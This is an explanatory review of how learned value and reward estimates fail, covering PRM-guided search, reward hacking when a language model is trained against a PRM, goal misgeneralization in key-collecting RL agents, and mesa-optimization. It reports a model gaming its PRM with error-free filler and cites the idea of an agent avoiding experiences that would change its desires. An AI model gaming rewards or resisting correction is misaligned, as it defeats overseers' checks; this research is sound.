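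They trace these results to unreliable scores early in a solution. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on most other problem sets than on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM had trained on. About 30 steps from the end, it was equally weak whether or not the PRM had trained on the problem set.

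Some of the decline toward earlier steps would occur even with a perfect PRM, because it would give a correct partial solution a high score when a later mistake led to a wrong answer. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar problem sets is better evidence of extrapolation error, although the unfamiliar problems may also differ in difficulty.

### The extreme-value argument

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain how a search can fail with a PRM whose errors are moderate. They assume that each score is the true value plus a limited systematic error and independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. The probability that this candidate can no longer lead to the right answer is at least

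Φ(λ/σ)ᵐ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ⁿ]

where m is the number of viable candidates and n the number of dead ends. Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula holds for any number λ, which sets a cutoff. The first factor is the probability that the noise leaves every viable candidate below the cutoff, and the second is the probability that at least one dead end exceeds it.

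Suppose one viable candidate has a true value of 2, every dead end has a true value of 0, and σ is 1. With the cutoff at 2, λ is 0. The viable candidate scores below 2 half the time, and each dead end scores above 2 only 2.3% of the time. With one dead end, the bound is therefore about 1%. With 15 dead ends, at least one exceeds the cutoff 29% of the time, and the bound is 15%. With 63, the figures are 77% and 38%.

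The PRM is equally accurate in all three cases, and only the number of chances for a large error changes, as in the maximization bias of Q-learning. A weak language model makes this worse because it proposes more dead ends and fewer viable steps. If four of the 64 candidates were viable, all four would have to score low, and the highest bound for any cutoff would be only about 7%. Sampling more candidates makes a viable one more likely to be available, but also gives more dead ends a chance to outscore it.

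The risk also accumulates over a long solution. If the search has a 5% chance of losing every viable candidate at each step, it has only a 36% chance of still having one after 20 steps. More accurate scores toward the end, which Joo and Klabjan assume, can't bring back a partial solution that the search discarded earlier.

Keeping several candidates should help. In the example with 63 dead ends, a search that keeps four candidates fails only if at least four dead ends exceed the cutoff, which lowers the bound from 38% to about 3%. But this assumes independent errors. Candidates for the same problem often contain the same flawed step in slightly different words, and a PRM that overrates one of them will probably overrate the others too, so they can take all four places.

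### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan's repair is to keep candidates that score well but differ from each other. Their method, maximin search, chooses a fixed number of candidates to maximize

total score − B√(sum of their pairwise similarities)

The similarities come from the PRM's internal features and lie between 0 and 1. The sum includes each candidate's similarity with itself, which is 1. B sets how large the PRM's errors might be. If similar candidates have similar errors, the second term is the largest total error the chosen set could have. The method therefore maximizes the lowest total value consistent with the scores.

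Suppose the search keeps two of three candidates. X scores 0.90, Y is almost a copy of X and scores 0.88, and Z takes a different approach and scores 0.80. Ordinary beam search keeps X and Y. Let B be 0.5, the similarity of X and Y 0.95, and the similarity of Z to both 0. The objective is then

X and Y: 1.78 − 0.5√(2 + 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.79
X and Z: 1.70 − 0.5√2 ≈ 0.99

Maximin search keeps X and Z. If the PRM has overrated the approach that X and Y share, the search still has Z as an alternative. The penalty doesn't identify which approach the PRM has overrated. If the search kept only one candidate, every candidate would receive the same penalty, so it wouldn't affect which one was chosen.

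Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small language models and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Language model and number of candidates | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
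| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search had the highest score or tied for it in 14 of 16 comparisons on four problem sets. The paper reports average relative gains of 17% to 35% over PRM beam search, but these depend heavily on AIME, a competition with 30 problems per year. On the 2024 problems, Phi's accuracy with 16 candidates doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, a gain of little more than one problem. Averaging the relative gains from the paper's results table gives about 26% to 28% with 16 candidates, but only 3% to 9% with 64.

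Maximin search also withstood noise better than PRM beam search. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores reduced the accuracy of beam search by 12.7% relative to its starting level and that of maximin search by 1.4%. The test used 100 problems. Because the noise was independent, the test did not show how the method handles the shared errors it was designed for.

### Search with uncertain scores

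Other methods try to measure how uncertain each score is. In Yu, Li and Wang (2025), *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, the value model gives each partial solution a distribution of possible values instead of a single number. The search randomly draws a value from each candidate's distribution and keeps candidates with high draws, so an uncertain candidate may be kept even if its average is low. For example, suppose a good candidate has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while a bad one has an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If both distributions are normal, the good candidate gets the higher value in about 31% of draws, whereas ordinary beam search would always rank the bad one higher.

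With 16 samples on GSM8K, this raised coverage from 85.8% with an ordinary value model to 90.5%. Repeated sampling without a value model covered 90.8%, so the method nearly closed the gap but gave no advantage. According to the paper, the uncertainty estimates were ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where Yu and colleagues had found the larger deficits.

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, give an example in which a process reward model (PRM) scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. When they ran the PRM repeatedly with random units switched off, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one. Subtracting each standard deviation from its score would reverse the ranking, giving 0.67 for the wrong step and 0.73 for the correct one. Across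 several pairs of language models and PRMs, they found that scores varied more when the solutions came from a language model unlike the one that generated the PRM's training data.

Song and colleagues prove that losses from wrong selections grow in proportion to the number of steps if a search ignores uncertainty, but more slowly if it takes uncertainty into account. The uncertainty-aware search averages scores from a growing number of random versions of the PRM and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it can't change their ranking, and the improvement comes entirely from the averaging. The proof assumes that the average score equals the true value, which excludes errors common to all versions, the kind that reward-model ensembles failed to remove. In practice, their method uses extra computation to re-evaluate candidates that look promising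 but uncertain. They report higher accuracy than other search methods on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) reports that a similar idea failed. Its method trains a second model to predict where the PRM is unreliable, and the search explores more next steps there. The second model did well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. During search, however, the method only matched beam search with ordinary instruction-following models. With models trained for long reasoning, results got worse as the search used more computation. The paper suggests that the search led to states unlike the training data of both models, which made both the PRM's scores and the second model's uncertainty predictions unreliable.

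The different results may depend on how each method estimates uncertainty, but the paper's explanation suggests that, in general, testing these estimates on solutions the language model writes without guidance gives little evidence of how reliable they are on the partial solutions a search will select. Developers would have to test them on the states the search itself reaches.

### Training a language model against a PRM

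Search changes which solutions the language model finishes, but not the model itself. Training changes the model and can push its solutions much further from those the PRM learned on. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They used GRPO, which compares several solutions to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

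With one PRM, from the Skywork series, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The language model had learned to write elaborate solutions that contained mistakes. With the other PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. This PRM identifies the first wrong step, and the reward for the whole solution was its lowest step score. The language model ended up writing only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which received the maximum score because it contained no error.

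To see how much of the Skywork score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain from training. The rest of the gain may not reflect correct reasoning, because a PRM can also overrate a solution's content.

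In this experiment the score was the reward, so trying an overrated solution did not correct its score. A wrong solution with a high score reinforced the behavior that had produced it. The small model could solve almost none of these problems, so it produced few correct solutions to learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training against a PRM would fail equally badly on problems that the model can often solve.

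### Learned scores and checkable rewards

Developers can avoid this failure when a program can check the result, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on code. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025; updated August 2026) describes such checks as the usual source of reward for training reasoning models on tasks with verifiable answers. GRPO needs no value network, so training that combines it with these checks can work without any learned estimate of value.

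According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, learned scores still have three main uses: choosing or guiding solutions when the model runs, filtering solutions for training data, and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. PRMs are often better at choosing or guiding solutions than models that score only whole solutions, provided their step scores are reliable. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewards based on the final result can work better and PRMs can lead to severe reward hacking, where the language model learns to raise the score without doing the task better. Liu and colleagues also find that many reward models still generalize poorly to new subjects, difficulty levels and styles of reasoning. It is not publicly known how much the leading commercial systems rely on learned scores, but most of the training in mathematics and programming can use rewards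 based on checking answers, which is easy in those fields.

Checks of this kind need a known answer or a precise test, and they usually judge only the finished solution, so they don't show which partial solution to continue. A learned value model can help make that choice if its training data are broad enough. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning traces. It scores blocks of text, so nobody has to define where a step begins and ends. When this model guided the search, DeepSeek's reasoning models performed better as computation increased. The PRM searches of Yu and colleagues and of Cinquin and colleagues had not reliably achieved this.

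## Instrumental value in new situations: the agent that collects keys it cannot use

In most of the failures described so far, the training data gave no support for the high value, because the torque was untried or loops were too rare for the network to learn to judge them. But a value can also be correct throughout training and become wrong when circumstances change. In a game where keys open chests and opening a chest earns a reward, a key has instrumental value because it leads to reward. If the agent later has more keys than there are chests, the extra keys are worth nothing, but a network that learned to value keys may still rate them highly.

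### Scarce keys and surplus keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the opposite ratio.

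The agents learned from screen images with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic method. They trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, and their weights stayed fixed during the tests.

In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though they could not use half of them. Sometimes an agent headed for the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving chests unopened. The average return was much lower than in the training mazes. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what earned reward in training.

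Some of this behavior only slightly reduced the agents' discounted return. At their discount factor of 0.999, a 100-step detour lowers the value of the last chest's reward by only about 10%. Chasing the inventory display was much worse, because it could prevent them from getting the reward at all.

During training, there was a chest for every key, so an agent that collected all the keys did as well as one that collected only as many as it could use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to collect keys because keys are less sparse than rewards. However, each chest opened used up one key, so in successful play agents collected keys about as often as they earned rewards.

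Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes, and mixed some test-style mazes into training. Agents given standard training put too much effort into collecting keys until about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys. In a simpler game, where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

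Rare counterexamples have little effect on the average return. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the mazes have surplus keys, an agent that fails completely in those mazes loses at most 0.01 on average. Trained agents often fall short of the best possible average return by more than that.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training the agent more often on mazes with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralize in this way. The method depends on knowing the best possible return. When a program calculated it exactly, the most flexible version worked even with very few surplus-key mazes in training. When the researchers instead used the highest return the agent had achieved so far, the same version did worse than standard training in the key game. If an agent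 has never opened more than one of three chests, its estimated regret is zero, so the method doesn't select that maze for extra training.

### What the critic and the actor learned

Langosco and colleagues did not measure how highly the critic valued surplus keys. Their evidence about critics comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

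Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to assign the coin's value to the end of the level, where the coin used to be.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, even though the two shared most of their network.

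This disagreement makes it risky to infer the critic's values from the agent's behavior. In the key game, the actor clearly favored surplus keys, but the critic might have assigned them a high value, a slight one or none at all.

More varied training also helped in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent coped with coins anywhere in the level.

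### How value moves from the chest to the key

Suppose an agent picks up a key, walks to a chest and opens it for a reward of 1, taking one step for each. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are

At the chest with a key: 1
Holding a key, one step from the chest: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
Next to the key, before picking it up: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Temporal-difference learning finds these values by working backward from the end. Suppose all three start at 0 and each update moves a value all the way to its target. In the first episode, only the value at the chest changes, because only that step earns a reward. In the second, the value of holding the key rises to 0.9. In the third, the value of standing next to the key rises to 0.81. The agent now has a correct reason to pick up the key, even though the key itself never earns a reward.

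The value function stores only the number 0.9, with no record that it depends on the chest. This would be harmless in a lookup table, because holding a key when no chest remains is a different state with its own entry. That entry would stay at 0 until the agent reached that state.

A network describes both states with shared features. Let k be 1 if the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise, let c be 1 if a closed chest remains, and let the network's value be

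V = w₁k + w₂c + b

Chests outnumber keys in training, so c is always 1. The training data contain states with a key and a chest, worth 0.9, and states with a chest but no key left in the maze, worth 0. If the weights all start at 0, gradient descent ends at w₁ = 0.9, w₂ = 0 and b = 0. The resulting model fits the data perfectly, but it predicts 0.9 instead of 0 for a key without a chest.

The training data show that a chest is useless without a key, but they don't show that a key is useless without a chest. A formula that multiplied k by c would fit the data just as well and give the right answer in the new state.

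The error can grow with the number of keys. If the agent holds k keys and m chests remain, the value is roughly 0.9 times the smaller of k and m, ignoring the extra delay for later chests. In training, k is never larger than m, so 0.9k fits the data. With 10 keys and 3 chests, 0.9k gives 9, but the value is roughly 2.7. ReLU networks tend to extrapolate linearly beyond their training data, so this error is plausible, though nobody has measured it in the key game.

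### Three reasons for collecting useless keys

An agent might choose a surplus key for any of these reasons:

- Random upward error: the network has no basis for judging the new situation, and its guess for the key happens to be too high. In another training run, it might overrate a wall or a corner instead.
- Generalized instrumental value: keys led to reward in training, and the network carries their value to situations that look similar. The same error should appear in most training runs and should disappear once the agent learns that surplus keys don't pay.
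- Valuing keys for themselves: the agent knows that surplus keys lead to no reward but still gives up reward to get them.

The overestimates in offline learning are evidence for the first kind of error. Some are systematic, such as the preference for extreme torques, but they come from the network's shape, not from any past usefulness of those torques. Self-excitation and generalized instrumental value both depend on shared weights, but the offline experiments did not test whether a useful action keeps its estimated value after its use is removed.

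Extrapolation errors provide no evidence that agents value a means for its own sake, because an offline agent that overrates an action has never had the chance to learn that the action yields no reward.

Generalized instrumental value fits the agents' behavior in the key game better than random error does, because different training runs produced the same preference for the objects that had been useful. The agents' attraction to pictures of keys in the inventory also suggests that they responded to what keys look like. But the agents' weights were fixed in the test mazes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the preference would have lasted if they had kept learning there.

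### From a wrong value to a misplaced goal

One could argue from such errors to a more general worry, that agents will acquire goals their designers never rewarded. The argument needs five premises:

1. Training gives a high value to whatever reliably leads to reward, such as a key.
2. The network also gives that value to the key in new situations where it no longer leads to reward.
3. The agent chooses its actions by these values.
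4. The errors favor the same thing in many different situations, so the agent pursues it consistently.
5. The agent continues to pursue it after learning that it doesn't pay.

Premise 1 follows from how temporal-difference learning works. Premise 2 is likely for keys, and the CoinRun critic's response to the end wall is a measured example. If premises 3 and 4 also hold, an agent can use its skills to pursue something useless, which is enough to do damage. Only premise 5 distinguishes a goal from a mistake about what will bring reward.

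### Coherent preferences and plain incompetence

Premise 4 fails if an agent's errors in new situations are unrelated to one another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze. They trained 108 agents, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often of kinds it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

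If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score per object should predict them. Brown and Young fitted such scores to three quarters of the data with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players, and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Shape usually influenced the choices more than color.

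The preferences were therefore mostly coherent, although the agents had never had to choose between these objects during training. But the agents had been rewarded directly for these objects, so the study does not show that preferences for objects that are only a means to reward would be equally coherent.

Other agents perform badly in new environments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, including simplified versions. Performance dropped on most of the variations, and the paper concludes that the agents had learned shortcuts. An agent that gets stuck next to a key might therefore be incompetent rather than seeking keys.

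Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish the two, which compares how well an agent's path fits pursuing some goal with how well it fits a simple rule linking each observation to an action. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for paths to the wrong place and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random. They had generated these paths to illustrate each type of failure, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They did not apply the method to the key game, where the evidence for pursuit is that the agents navigated well and collected all the keys.

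### Acting without the critic

Premise 3 is false for the agents in the key game. PPO uses the critic only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. After training, the actor chooses every move, and the critic's values have no effect.

Every key in training was worth collecting, so even a critic with correct values would have taught the actor to approach keys. In the test mazes, the actor could keep approaching them even if the critic valued surplus keys at 0. The key game is evidence about how policies generalize, and it would support the argument's conclusion even without premise 2.

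A policy can also fail without appearing to prefer any object. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a corridor in which the agent has to collect a key at one end and take it to a door at the other. In training, the agent always starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it heads for the door. It can therefore learn to rely on its location and ignore whether it has the key. Placed farther along the corridor without a key, it walks to the door anyway. The policy is repeating the move that was right at that location in training, although the behavior looks like indifference to keys.

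Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is about agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward than the pizza. Turner argues that we shouldn't assume training produces such agents. The key collectors fit that view, since they passed up available rewards to collect keys. But Turner's argument doesn't imply that agents will pursue whatever used to lead to reward.

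Premise 3 does hold for agents that choose actions by their estimated values, where a wrong value can directly produce a wrong choice. Q-learning agents choose this way, as do KataGo and the guided searches through a language model's reasoning, at least in part.

### Whether experience corrects the value

An agent that values surplus keys will collect them and receive no reward for them. If it is still learning, this should correct its value estimate. Suppose it holds a key that it values at 0.9, no chest remains, and the episode continues. There is no reward and the next state is of the same kind, so each full update multiplies the value by the discount factor, here 0.9. After 21 updates, the value is below 0.1. If the episode ended instead of continuing, the first full update would set the value to 0.

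The network also has to lower the value of surplus keys without lowering the value of useful ones. The formula from the earlier example can do this with V = 0.9k + 0.9c − 0.9, which is correct for a key with a chest, a key alone and a chest alone. But it gives −0.9 to a state with neither, which should be worth 0. A larger network can avoid this error, though it still has to generalize from the corrected states to others.

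Agents whose weights no longer change can't make the correction. Even in an agent that keeps learning, old values may remain if no experience contradicts them. In Brown and Young's experiment, agents trained to reach one object and then another still valued features of the first. The second-stage mazes in this comparison did not contain the first object, so the agents had no chance to reach it and learn that it was now worthless. Their old preference persisted without contrary evidence, which weakens the result's apparent support for premise 5.

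Steven Byrnes describes two further obstacles in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), which is about a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) built like the human brain. The first is that an agent that understands how it learns may avoid experiences that would change its desires, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't get addicted. The second is what Scott Alexander calls a "trapped prior". If the mere idea of spiders causes a person strong fear, the fear itself can act as evidence that spiders are frightening, and even thousands of harmless encounters may not remove it.

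Neither obstacle applies well to the key collectors, which did not understand their own training and approached surplus keys instead of avoiding them. Bootstrapping slightly resembles a trapped prior, since the target for a surplus key comes entirely from the network's own prediction, but discounting gradually shrinks that prediction.

According to Byrnes, goal misgeneralization results from failing to update an agent's desires, but continued updating fits them so closely to the reward function that the agent exploits the function's flaws. Stopping the updates early to prevent this would preserve whatever instrumental values the agent had at the time.

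### Estimates, desires and learned objectives

A value estimate may not amount to a goal, even if it lasts. An agent that takes a surplus key because it predicts a return of 0.9 is wrong about the key's consequences, but that doesn't mean it wants keys.

Byrnes's framework gives the value function a larger role. One learning process builds a model of the world, and another, temporal-difference learning or something similar, adjusts what the agent finds good or bad. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates the world model, while trying a new activity and enjoying it updates the value function and creates a new desire. The value function determines how attractive a plan seems to the agent, so in this framework a high value for keys is a desire for keys. Whether that desire lasts still depends on later updates.

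*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition of a learned objective. It calls the training algorithm the base optimizer, because the algorithm searches for network weights that score well. If the resulting network itself runs an optimization algorithm, it is a mesa-optimizer and has its own objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the one used in training. A network can score well in training without optimizing for anything itself, so a wrong value for surplus keys is not a learned objective in this sense. Showing that the network has one would require evidence that it searches among possible actions for those that yield more keys. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

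Turner's account concerns what policy-gradient training produces, Byrnes's concerns an agent whose value function evaluates its plans, and Hubinger and colleagues' concerns a network that has learned to search. Evidence for one account therefore doesn't automatically support the others.

An error in the reward function can also turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines reward functions learned from people's choices. Someone who prefers a clip that ends with the agent holding a key probably does so because the key will be useful later, but standard methods attribute the choice to the reward within the clip. The paper proves that in an idealized case with unlimited data, where people compare single moves, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

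They use a three-state example to show how much harm this can do. A common state has a reward of 0, an instrumental state has a reward of −1, and a final state has a large reward, say 20. The agent leaves the common state with a probability of only 0.01 per step, passes through the instrumental state to the final one, and returns to the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the instrumental state is 1 instead of −1. The cycle then appears to yield 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state appears to yield 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step.

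More experience would not correct this agent, because each step in the instrumental state earns the learned reward and its critic would be accurate. This is the clearest way an agent could come to value a means for its own sake, but it requires the error to be in the reward itself, which was not the case in the key game or in offline overestimation.

### A devaluation test

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit. An animal might learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive and see whether the animal still presses the lever. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often link goal-directed behavior to planning with a model of the world, and habits to learning without a model. More recent accounts question the second link and explain habits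 by repetition instead.

A similar test could separate the explanations for key collecting:

1. Train several agents from different starting weights in mazes where keys are scarce.
2. Freeze a copy of each agent and offer it a surplus key and an unfamiliar object at equal distances. Record its choices and the critic's values.
3. Let the original agents keep learning in mazes without chests. Put keys directly into their inventories, so that they learn what surplus keys are worth without practicing how to collect or avoid them. Continue until the critic's value for a surplus key is close to 0 and its value for a useful key is still high.
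4. In new mazes, make each agent choose between a surplus key and a small reward. In some mazes, make the key reachable only with a skill the agent learned for another purpose, such as pushing a block.
5. Let the agents continue learning, and measure how long they keep giving up the reward and how large a reward they give up.

The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Before devaluation | After devaluation |
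|---|---|---|
| Random upward error | Different training runs favor different objects | Agents lose interest in keys if they had overrated them |
| Generalized instrumental value | Most runs favor keys | The preference fades as the lower value spreads back to the choice |
| Keys valued for themselves | Most runs favor keys | Agents give up reward for keys and use other skills to reach them |
| Habit | Most runs favor keys | Agents approach keys in the familiar way but don't find new ways to reach them |

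The row for habit is necessary because a PPO agent would probably keep collecting keys at first. Step 3 corrects the critic, but the actor has not yet been trained to leave keys alone. A Q-learning agent might also continue for a while, until the lower value of holding a surplus key propagates back to the action of picking one up. Neither result would show that the agent values keys for themselves.

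Enough further training should remove any behavior that reduces reward, including pursuing keys for their own sake, so the test can only measure how hard the preference is to train away. An agent that acts purely on accurate estimates of future reward can't give up reward to collect a useless key. A lasting preference would therefore have to come from another part of the agent, such as its actor or a learned search.

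### Experiments that come close

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few unnecessary moves, but 75% of them were toward the key.

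In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half expected if it had no preference between the paths. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

This is close to step 2 of the test. The model was shown the whole grid, which had no door to open. But the researchers had not trained it in a game that rewarded collecting keys, and its tendency to pursue them may come from the many texts in which a key matters. They also did not let it learn from collecting useless keys and then test it again.

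Agents in the experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues could learn that surplus keys are useless, and they stopped overcollecting when training included enough mazes that taught this. But those mazes were in the mixture from the beginning, so the agents may never have formed the preference. Brown and Young trained in two stages, which allowed a preference to form before the task changed, but in the comparison where old values persisted, the first object was absent from the second stage. Adding that object to the second-stage mazes, where reaching it would take time and earn no reward, would test whether the preference also persists when agents encounter evidence against it.
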